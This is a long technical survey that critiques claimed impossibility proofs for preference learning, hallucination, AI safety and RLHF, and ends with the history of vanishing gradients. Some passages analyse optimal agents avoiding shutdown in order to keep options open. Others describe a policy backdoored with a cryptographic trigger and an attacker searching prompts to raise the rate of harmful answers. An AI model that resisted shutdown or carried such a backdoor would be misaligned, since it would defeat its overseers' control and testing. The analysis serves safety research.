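Whitfill and Slocum have a simpler proof that comparisons are insufficient. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one prompt. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must give them both the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

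According to the abstract, no algorithm relying solely on ordinal comparisons can systematically find the preferred model, but the proof covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Asking people which of two improvements matters more is also asking for a comparison, and the answer would show which developer is which. The standard is strict too, since an algorithm fails if it ever returns anything but the best model, even if the loss is tiny.

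Their own remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The reward model then learns to match these amounts, by minimising the average of

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

where $w$ is what a labeller would pay to go from answer $y$ to answer $y'$. With enough data, and if the amounts reflect what people really value, this finds the best model. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Labellers said that each one took about 6–10% longer than a simple choice. This is much less than it would take to cancel out the extra information, if the amounts are reliable.

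Three experiments test whether the amounts help:

- In a small experiment with 401 cases, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary Direct Preference Optimization. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the amounts gave the right result in 92% of those.
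- With simulated labels from a reward model, training on exact differences in reward gave a model with 50% higher average reward. It did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary training did after more than 14,000.
- With human labels and a full-sized training run, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% against 51.1%. Weighting each case by the amount at stake widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. On differences of style, training on the amounts did worse, 55.6% against 66.7%.

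The small experiment is the most convincing because it checks the result against what people wanted overall. The simulation shows only what perfect ratings could achieve. The full training run had a result in the expected direction, but both methods scored close to chance on the unweighted measure, so it provides little evidence of how much a well-trained chatbot would gain.

The main objection to numerical feedback is that people's numbers are noisy and poorly calibrated. Casper and colleagues cite a result that, when common assumptions fail, rankings learned from ratings on a fixed scale can even be the reverse of the true ones. Whitfill and Slocum reply that money is a familiar scale, that labellers only judge the difference between two answers, and that dividing each labeller's amounts by the spread of those amounts corrects for people who name larger sums. They also found that a model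 trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This suggests the amounts aren't pure noise, although a model trained to predict amounts has an advantage at that task.

Numbers don't have to be accurate to be useful. In the example with the medical error, the first improvement was worth 100 and the others 0.4 in total. If labellers put the first at a third of its value and the others at three times theirs, the first would still be worth far more, at 33 against 1.2. Random errors also average out over many labellers, but shared errors don't, and since nobody in these experiments actually paid, people may have overstated what some improvements were worth to them. If everyone exaggerated everything by the same factor, the best model wouldn't change, but if people exaggerated more about vivid, trivial faults, training would focus too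 much on fixing them.

So comparisons within a prompt can't show how much each prompt matters, and more of the same data won't help. The claim that human feedback in general can't show it is much weaker. Even rough numbers would help with the largest differences in importance, where mistakes do the most harm.

### Separating goals from errors

Numerical ratings and comparisons are both behaviour, and behaviour reflects people's mistakes as well as their goals. Someone who prefers a confident but wrong answer may value confidence, or may value truth and have been misled. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine which explanation is correct.

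They describe a person with two components. The reward function $R$ contains the person's goals. The planner $p$ turns those goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. Together they produce the person's behaviour, $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who wants to help the person has to work backwards from $\pi$ to $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows $\pi$, what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. They show that any reward function could still be the right one. The one-line proof is that for any $R$, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$.

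Nobody believes in such a planner, but preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A few extra instructions can turn the shortest program for the behaviour into an explanation in which the person wants nothing and just acts this way, or in which their only goal is to do exactly what they do. No explanation can be much shorter than these, because any explanation can be used to generate the behaviour.

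The reverse of the right explanation is also almost as short. Define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person who tries to be kind and sometimes fails behaves exactly like a person who tries to be cruel and is so bad at it that they are usually kind. Changing two signs adds very little to the program. An assistant that adopted the reversed explanation would help the person be cruel.

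Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the reasonable explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that human biases are intricate, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from errors. But complicated behaviour needs a long program under any explanation, and the reasonable one might still be the shortest. Simplicity would then favour it, though perhaps only slightly. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, a reversed explanation that is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the reasonable one's weight. In another programming language, however, the reversed explanation could be the shorter one, and simplicity would favour it instead. Further observation couldn't correct that error, since both explanations already predict everything the person does.

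Assumptions about the planner can make it possible to infer the reward from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if a person always acts optimally, watching them in enough well-chosen environments leaves only superficial ambiguities about their reward, such as its units. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, in one special case, the behaviour of two suitably different agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant.

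People don't act optimally, and common assumptions about their behavior are often wrong. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most work assumes that people are neutral about risk, though they often aren't. A wrong assumption can cause harm. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

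Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with a weaker assumption, that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the reversed explanation can also be consistent across tasks. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's goals in some tasks. They tested both versions on simulated agents with biases in simple navigation tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that learned it planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it. Weaker assumptions can therefore remove the impossibility in principle without yet giving a method that works well.

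Another option is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want to win money, or to flatter Bob by letting him win. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is even stronger. If she stays in because her cards make her expect to win, she wants the money. If she stays in because Bob's confidence makes her expect to lose, she wants to flatter him. Researchers could therefore infer her motive from her reasoning, but not from the fact that she stayed in. This helps only if they can interpret the reasoning correctly, which is hard when it happens in a human brain.

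RLHF also depends on an assumption about the planner, though developers rarely describe it that way. The Bradley-Terry model treats people's mistakes as random, so the better answer is always more likely to be chosen. This gives a definite reward function, but the wrong one wherever people's mistakes are biased in one direction. Developers can improve the assumption by checking people's judgements on questions with known answers, but every method that learns goals from behaviour needs some assumption about the planner.

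### Why learning is still possible

Training data also leave a more ordinary gap, because more than one rule can fit them. For example, if every correct answer in the data also sounds confident, then "reward correct answers" and "reward confident answers" fit equally well. This gap lies behind two problems on Casper and colleagues' list, which are that reward models and policies can both generalise badly even from correct training data.

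An enormous number of rules usually fit the same dataset. Suppose a reward model only has to approve or reject answers, and ten yes-or-no features describe each answer completely, so there are 1,024 possible answers. After people label 1,000 of them, $2^{24}$ rules, or almost 17 million, still fit every label. For any unlabelled answer, half of those rules approve it and half reject it.

Like the no free lunch theorems, this argument applies to all learning, so it can't show that preference learning in particular is hopeless. Learning works because learners favour some rules over others, and because being right nearly all the time is usually good enough. Suppose a learner considers only the rules in some finite set $H$, one of which is correct. A rule that is wrong in more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases has a chance of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$ of fitting $n$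 random examples. The chance that any such rule in $H$ fits them all is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$, which is below $\delta$ once

$$n > \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With a million candidate rules, 1,843 examples are enough to be 99% sure that every rule that fits them is wrong in at most 1% of cases, so the learner can reach this accuracy without identifying the correct rule.

This guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the training examples, and in practice they often don't. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on general requests. The model trained on similar requests agreed with the test labels, which came from another reward model, 82% of the time. Two models trained on mostly safety-related comparisons agreed 74% and 75% of the time. The safety comparisons gave little information about many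 of the differences that mattered in the test, so these two models misgeneralised, but they still did much better than guessing.

Larger changes can leave the right action completely open, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show with a medical example. An AI system chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how well each one works for ordinary patients, two-fifths of whom have good blood pressure. Developers then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two different models of the world fit all the original data:

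| | Treatment 1 succeeds | Treatment 2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

More data on ordinary patients wouldn't help, because such data never show what happens when someone whose blood pressure would normally be poor takes the drug. The data still show that treatment 2's success rate with the drug is at most 80 percentage points higher than treatment 1's and at most 40 points lower. Without any data, the difference could be up to 100 points either way. Bellot and colleagues give an exact criterion for when such bounds rule out an action. The bounds usually rule out more when the new condition was already common in training.

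Developers can often reduce this kind of uncertainty by collecting data in which the competing rules disagree. Adding correct answers that sound hesitant, and wrong ones that sound confident, separates correctness from confidence in the data. A trial of both treatments with the second drug would settle the medical question. Casper and colleagues are right that no finite dataset covers every case, but better coverage can keep making failures rarer.

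Goals and errors are harder to separate, because the competing explanations agree about everything the person would ever do. In physics this would hardly matter because, as the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally good for making predictions. But an assistant that mistakes people's errors for their goals will help them make more errors, even if it predicts their behaviour perfectly.

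## Proofs about worst cases and ideal agents

Zhao and colleagues' theorem about comparisons is a worst-case result, so it proves only that a bad case exists. Many other claims about the limits of AI rest on such results. How much these results matter in practice depends on how common the bad cases are and whether anyone is looking for them. Other proofs concern ideal agents, which always take the best action for their goal. These proofs matter only if trained systems behave similarly.

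### Errors on infinitely many inputs

Language models sometimes make up facts, a fault known as hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid it entirely. They define hallucination broadly, assuming that every input has exactly one correct output and counting any other output as a hallucination.

The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number all the possible inputs, and number all the language models in some large family, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. Then choose correct answers that contradict the models. The correct answer to input 0 is anything except model 0's output, the correct answer to input 1 is anything except the outputs of models 0 and 1, and so on. If the outputs are numbers, the list might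 start like this:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Model 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Model 3 is right on inputs 0, 1 and 2 but wrong on input 3 and every later one. Every other model in the list is also wrong on every input from some point on, so each makes infinitely many errors. The list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which covers current language models. Better data or a better architecture doesn't help, because the list already contains the models that would result.

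Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthened this result but also proved that training can make the chance of a wrong answer on a randomly drawn input as small as desired. This holds whatever the correct answers are, given enough correct training examples from the same source as the inputs. The proof uses a training method that memorises the examples and returns nothing for any other input. Very long inputs are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough examples the method memorises nearly everything that people will ask.

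Both results are true because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose input 0 comes up half the time, input 1 a quarter of the time, input 2 an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on only the first thirty inputs makes infinitely many errors, but its chance of error is $2^{-30}$, less than one in a billion. It fails Xu and colleagues' standard of being right on every input but meets Suzuki and colleagues' standard of rarely being wrong on the inputs that come up.

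The second result doesn't mean that developers can make hallucinations rare in practice. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4.4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of up to twenty characters, far too many to memorise. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can work with much less data unless it assumes something about language. They also assume that the training answers are always correct and that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. So they have shown only that the diagonal argument doesn't explain why real models hallucinate, and that the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm.

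A model can also avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Xu and colleagues would count that answer as a hallucination unless it was the one correct output, but most users would not. A theorem about how often models hallucinate would be more relevant. Xu and colleagues mention one by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate for models with well-calibrated probabilities, even when the training data are perfect.

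### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made a bolder claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. According to their abstract, they formally prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, so any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) sets out the proof and disputes it. In the theorem, developers can sample situations paired with human behaviour. They have to find a program that responds like a human slightly more often than chance, and they are allowed to fail in most attempts. So this theorem, unlike Xu and colleagues', sets a very low standard of success.

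The proof works by showing that a fast learner would also solve a problem that is intractable under standard assumptions:

1. In the hard problem, each sample pairs a string of bits with one further bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which is the case.
2. Suppose that a fast learner for human-like behaviour exists, and run it on these samples.
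3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. If the program beats guessing, the first case holds, and otherwise the second.
4. The learner has therefore solved the hard problem quickly, so no such learner exists.

Guerzhoy objects to the second step. The learner only had to work on human behaviour, but the samples in the hard problem can come from any source that a fast program can imitate, including a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. A learner that works on human behaviour could therefore fail on these samples.

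Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof doesn't use any fact about human behaviour, so it also implies that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But neural networks have done this well since 2012. A defender could reply that intractability concerns how difficulty grows with size, while ImageNet has a fixed size. Guerzhoy's other example avoids this objection because it is easy for images of any size. The task is to decide whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the proof would also imply that it is intractable.

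The closest van Rooij and colleagues come to an answer is the point, which Guerzhoy attributes to their paper and to van Rooij, that the theorem covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes too little, since it still allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that hardly anyone would write.

Another possible defence is that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. But people have small working memories, so they usually need to write down the intermediate steps. A learner that sees those steps may have a much easier task, as with parity. If the steps or the encryption key are hidden, prediction can be impossible, but then a human observer couldn't predict the behaviour either.

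According to a later paper, Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the proof does show that some functions that are easy to sample can't be learned efficiently. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable, but language models already give human-like replies to written questions far more often than chance, and the formal standard requires no more than that.

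### The substitution test

Guerzhoy's argument suggests a general way to test an impossibility proof by replacing its target with a similar problem that people have already solved and going through the proof again. If every step still works, either a premise is false or the mathematics doesn't describe the original claim. If a step fails, that step probably contains the fact about the target that the proof needs.

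The proof that four comparisons can't sort four items passes this test. If we replace four comparisons with five, which are enough, the proof fails at the right point, because there are then more patterns of answers than orders.

The test also shows that Xu and colleagues' proof depends on choosing the correct answers after seeing the models. The proof fails for adding whole numbers, because nobody can redefine the sums to contradict a calculator. Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal setting is part of it, but this doesn't show that any task people care about has correct answers chosen this way.

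If a proof fails the test, its conclusion may still be true but needs other support. Passing the test doesn't establish the conclusion, since a premise can be specific to the target and still be false.

### "The Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* to give five independent proofs that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. A useful way to test them is to substitute into them the task of deciding whether more than half the points in a black-and-white picture are black. A perceptron can do this by giving every point the same weight.

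Yao argues, among other things, that safe systems are extremely rare. A system that reads $m$ bits and gives a yes-or-no answer could compute any of $2^{2^m}$ functions. If only one of them is safe, the safe share is 1 in 65,536 for four bits and about 1 in $10^{308}$ for ten. But the function that gives the right answer for every picture is just as rare, and a perceptron can still learn it because training doesn't pick functions at random.

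The premise that only one function is safe is also doubtful. Yao's example is the function that always outputs 0, which is useless but among the easiest programs to write. If only ten of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs have a required safe answer, and any answer is safe for the rest, then one function in 1,024 is safe.

A second, geometric argument comes from Yao, who claims that the safe settings of a network's weights have no volume, so training will almost certainly miss them. One version assumes most of what the argument has to prove, because it takes as an axiom that the safe set is thin, like a wire in a room that a randomly drawn curve would almost certainly miss.

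In another version, Yao tries to prove that the safe set has no volume by arguing that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can make any safe network unsafe. But Yao also states in the proof that the margin of safety changes continuously with the weights, so a network with some margin to spare stays safe under small enough changes, and such networks do take up volume. Yao's simulation is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%, whereas random sampling would almost never find even one member of a set with no volume.

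Yao's strongest result is about how hard it is to check that a system is safe. For any logical formula, one can build a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true, so the policy is always safe exactly when the formula is true for every input. Deciding whether such a policy is always safe is coNP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that can confirm for every formula that none exist.

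The proof is correct, but it depends on the premise that a verifier must handle every possible policy and guarantee safety on every input. If we replace "acts safely" with "multiplies correctly", the same proof applies to computer chips. Yet engineers have verified hardware for decades, as Yao acknowledges, because they only need to verify particular chips, which they can design to be easy to check. Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model, but the theorem doesn't show that it's impossible.

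The proof covers only tolerances below $2^{-m}$, which is already less than one in a billion at 30 bits and shrinks as systems get larger. This contradicts Yao's further claim that the result covers realistic tolerances, such as one failure in a billion, for any sufficiently complex system. About 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would give 99% confidence that a system meets the one-in-a-billion tolerance, as long as real inputs resemble the test inputs.

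### The RLHF trilemma

In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, withstand attacks and changing conditions, and be feasible to compute. They claim that meeting the first two requirements for a global population takes at least $2^d$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context.

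This claim assumes that the possible disturbances can form any set, much as van Rooij and colleagues assume an arbitrary distribution. Under that assumption, finding the worst disturbance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it is unlikely to exist. But some problems have structure that makes a huge number of cases manageable. A grid of 400 points can show $2^{400}$ black-and-white pictures, too many to handle separately, yet a perceptron can decide whether a given picture is mostly black by adding up 400 numbers. To show that RLHF is different, Sahoo and colleagues would need to show that human values and realistic disturbances have no such structure to exploit. They acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings.

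They also say that the number of samples needed grows with the size of the population, and that true global representation takes 10 to 100 million. But their definition of representativeness only requires an accurate estimate of how much people value a policy on average. If each person's valuation is between 0 and 1, a random sample of $n$ people gives an estimate that is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most

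$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With a random sample of about 38,000 people, the chance of an error above 0.01 is at most one in a thousand, whether they are drawn from a city or the whole world. Comparing a million candidate policies at once would take about 107,000 people. Recruiting a random sample of the world would be hard for reasons other than the size of its population.

The definition also fails to capture the problem that motivated it. A policy that serves only the majority counts as perfectly representative if developers have estimated its average value correctly. Condorcet cycles and the results on distortion describe the difficulty of serving people who disagree much better than this definition does. Even Sahoo and colleagues write that current systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits".

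### Harmful answers that never reach zero

Preference learning has a simpler impossibility result. The ideal KL-penalised policy cannot rule out any answer that the starting model could give, because it multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a positive number.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call training of this kind support-preserving. They prove that if training multiplies the probabilities of harmful answers by positive factors, a model that could give harmful answers before training still can afterwards. The result covers RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization, except where a step such as discarding unlikely words during text generation sets probabilities to exactly zero.

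The theorem gives no indication of how small the probability becomes. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 times, and training multiplies its probability by $e^{-10}$ relative to the other answers. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.001 \times e^{-10}}{0.999 + 0.001 \times e^{-10}} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 4.5 in 100 million. If people sent this prompt a billion times a day, they would get about 45 harmful answers a day. With a penalty of $e^{-20}$ they would get one roughly every 16 months. The theorem is equally true in both cases. It also applies to the answer "5" to the question "What is 2 + 2?", which hardly anyone worries about.

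These small numbers depend on the reward model giving every harmful answer a lower score than harmless ones. Suppose it gives 1% of harmful answers the same score as harmless ones. Those answers keep their old probability, so the total chance of harm is about 1 in 100,000, more than 200 times higher than if the model had scored them all correctly. Doubling the penalty would hardly reduce it. So in practice, mistakes in the reward model can matter far more than the formula never reaching zero.

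### Do optimal agents seek power?

Casper and colleagues list the tendency of optimal agents to seek power as a fundamental problem. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which defines power, roughly, as the ability to achieve many different goals.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes, and each of the four outcomes has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards to the outcomes, and shutting down is best in six of them. In the other 18, an optimal agent stays on because it can't reach the best outcome otherwise. With a thousand other outcomes, it would shut down in one of every 1,001 assignments. The theorem extends this reasoning to environments where one action leads to more options than another in a suitably symmetrical way.

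One objection is that trained systems aren't optimal agents. In RLHF, the KL penalty even prevents the policy from maximising reward. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli acknowledged in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal. They replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, which means roughly that changing an agent's target can redirect its choices towards other outcomes.

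For example, suppose the agent chooses each of the four outcomes with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{reward})$, so it often makes mistakes. Across the 24 assignments, it still shuts down only 25% of the time on average, because each outcome gets each reward equally often. The theorem doesn't cover a program that shuts down regardless of its rewards, because such a program can't be retargeted.

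The later theorem answers the objection about optimality, but it still counts every target equally, and developers don't choose targets at random. Someone who wants a system to shut down when asked can deliberately pick one of the six suitable assignments. Similarly, training finds neural network weights that can recognise a cat, even though most settings of the weights can't. Turner and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to expect power-seeking only if training leaves a system's goals largely to chance.

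The number of options also matters when developers choose the right target but measure it imperfectly. Suppose shutting down is worth 2, every alternative is worth 0, and the reward model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. With one alternative, an agent that maximises the estimated reward wrongly stays on about 8% of the time. With a thousand alternatives and the same error distribution, the highest estimate among them is typically about 3.2, so the agent usually stays on.

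### When something searches for the worst case

The main reason not to dismiss worst-case results is that an AI system or a human attacker may seek out edge cases instead of meeting them at random. Yao argues that capable AI systems are powerful optimisers and will do this if their objectives are misaligned. Human attackers do it too, for instance when they make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

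An attacker can make the KL-penalised policy much more likely to give a harmful answer by searching for a better prompt. The starting model's base rate of 1 in 1,000 was for one prompt. If the attacker finds another where the starting model would give a harmful answer 99% of the time, the same penalty of $e^{-10}$ leaves a probability of about 0.45%. That is almost 100,000 times higher than before, and an attacker who sends the prompt 1,000 times has about a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An average over ordinary users' prompts would not reveal this risk.

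Yao mentions Quicksort, a popular sorting method that is slow in the worst case but fast on average. It needs about 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but simple versions can need 500 billion on an unlucky list. An opponent who knows how the program works can supply such a list deliberately. Programmers can defend against this by having the program make some choices at random. The worst case can still occur, but an opponent can't reliably cause it by preparing a list in advance.

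Whether a search makes a worst-case proof relevant depends on what the searcher controls. Attackers can choose prompts, so their searches make the never-zero calculation and the robustness part of the RLHF trilemma relevant. Search doesn't make the diagonal argument relevant, because nobody can change the correct answers to contradict a model. It doesn't make van Rooij and colleagues' proof relevant either, because no opponent can replace human behaviour with the output of a cryptographic function.

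Yao's results on verification become more relevant when developers don't trust whoever trained the model. Yao describes a policy that behaves safely until it receives a trigger that depends on a secret cryptographic key. Someone who controlled training could build in such a trigger, and testers or outside attackers without the key would have to break the cryptography to find it.

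## Repeated failure in practice: vanishing gradients and loss of variety

Most claims that a method has reached its limit rest on years of failed attempts rather than on a proof. Neural networks are a well-documented case. After backpropagation became popular, researchers wanted to train networks with many layers, as well as recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in their hidden units. In principle these networks could do the tasks they were given, but training got harder with every extra layer or step and usually failed past a certain number.

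### A product of small numbers

Training a recurrent network on 100 items is like training a 100-layer network whose layers all share the same weights. Backpropagation carries the error back from the end, and each step multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of a unit's curve. Along one path of $q$ steps, the error gets multiplied by

$$\prod_{m=1}^{q} w_m \, \sigma'(z_m), \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) \le 0.25$$

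With weights of 1, ten steps multiply the error by at most $0.25^{10}$, about one in a million. Training then hardly changes how the network handles early inputs, even if the right answer depends on them. If the factors are above 1, the error explodes instead: a factor of 1.5 per step multiplies it by more than 600 million after 50 steps.

Sepp Hochreiter worked this out in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*. He estimated an average slope of 0.22 for units in normal use and started training with weights of about 0.1. Multiplying these gives a factor of 0.022 per step, so only about one part in 100,000 of the error survives three steps on a single path. A network has many paths, but their contributions partly cancel.

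The analysis also ruled out some obvious fixes, as Hochreiter's later article *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* explains. Large weights push units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid curve is nearly flat. At an output of 0.99 the slope is about 0.01, so a weight would have to exceed 100 to keep the error signal from shrinking. A higher learning rate enlarges the corrections for recent and distant inputs by the same factor, so the recent ones still dominate.

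In a simple test from the article, a network reads either x or y, then a fixed series of other symbols, and has to repeat the first symbol at the end. With a gap of four steps, a standard gradient method learned this in up to 78% of trials, after about a million training sequences. With a gap of ten steps, it never succeeded, even after five million.

### Why a stable memory blocks learning

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, reduced the problem to storing one bit. Only the first few inputs determine the right answer, and everything after them is noise. Their smallest network was a single unit that feeds its output back to itself with weight $w$:

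$$a_t = w \tanh(a_{t-1}) + h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the input. If $w$ is above 1, the unit has two resting states, one positive and one negative, so it can hold a bit. Training often failed on 20-step sequences when the noise was strong or the initial $w$ was small, and success became very rare as the sequences got longer.

Increasing $w$ makes this unit's memory more secure but also makes the gradient vanish faster. With $w = 1.25$, inputs smaller than about 0.08 can never flip the bit, and near a resting state each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.62, leaving about 7 parts in 100,000 after 20 steps. With $w = 2$, the memory withstands inputs up to about 0.53, but each step multiplies the gradient by 0.17, leaving less than one part in a thousand trillion after 20 steps.

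Bengio and colleagues proved a general version. To store a bit reliably despite noise, a network has to pull its state back after each small disturbance. But then the effect of a small change to an early state also fades, and the gradient, which measures that effect, vanishes. If the network doesn't pull its state back, the gradient need not vanish, but small disturbances can grow until they erase the bit.

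The proof assumes that the network stores information in resting states (or repeating cycles) that attract nearby states, withstands noise for any length of time, and learns by gradient descent. The paper leaves the case of chaotic systems open and says explicitly that training a recurrent network on a particular task is not impossible. It also reports that training on short sequences first can help, and that simulated annealing, a form of random search, solved all three test problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods.

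Random search later showed more directly that these failures came from gradient descent, not from the networks or the tasks. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) reports that guessing all the weights at random until a guess worked solved many of the published test problems faster than the algorithms proposed for them. Good weights therefore existed and weren't rare, though guessing isn't practical for larger networks.

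### The condition each remedy removed

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own remedy was the long short-term memory (LSTM), a network with memory cells that add to their contents instead of recomputing them:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + i_t \, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the new information and $i_t$ is an input gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to control. The old contents keep a weight of exactly 1, and $1^{1000} = 1$, so the error inside the cell neither shrinks nor grows over 1,000 steps. An earlier network had also used addition, but later inputs kept disturbing its memory. The gate prevents most of these disturbances by closing when an input is irrelevant.

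This gets around the 1994 proof without contradicting it. The cell is not an attractor, because it doesn't pull its contents back after a disturbance. Instead, the gate protects it from noise. The protection is imperfect because the gate never closes completely, but a memory that lasts 1,000 steps is still useful. In Hochreiter's experiments, the LSTM learned the repeat-the-first-symbol task every time with a gap of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences. On a harder task, it needed about 30,000 sequences for a gap of 50 steps and 49,000 for a gap of 1,000.

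Other remedies changed the factors in the product. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is either 1 or 0, which removes the ceiling of 0.25. But ReLUs can easily make the gradients of a recurrent network explode because their outputs have no upper limit, as *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio proposed handling exploding gradients by scaling down any gradient that gets too large.

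Better initialisation removed the assumption that weights start out too small. In a network with 100 units per layer, random weights with a standard deviation of 0.05 roughly halve a signal at each layer (ignoring the units' nonlinearity), which leaves about a millionth after 20 layers. A standard deviation of 0.1 keeps the signal about the same size. Initialisation controls only the start of training, so developers also added normalisation layers, which rescale the signals throughout. Transformers later avoided the long chain of steps between distant positions by using attention to connect them directly, though the computation required grows with the square of the text's length.

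### Why healthy gradients weren't enough

By 2015 these methods let networks with tens of layers start learning, but another problem appeared. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks with 20 and 56 layers on a set of small images. The deeper network made more errors, even on the training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. It should have been able to do at least as well, because it could have copied the 20 layers and used the other 36 to pass the result on unchanged. Training didn't find those weights or any others as good.

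Their remedy, the residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output. A block of layers computes $x + F(x)$, so it only has to learn $F(x) = 0$ to pass $x$ on unchanged. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this reduced the error of a 34-layer network from 28.5% to 25.0%, while the error of an 18-layer network stayed at 27.9%. They trained networks of up to 152 layers, and a combination of their networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition with an error of 3.57%, counting an image as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses.

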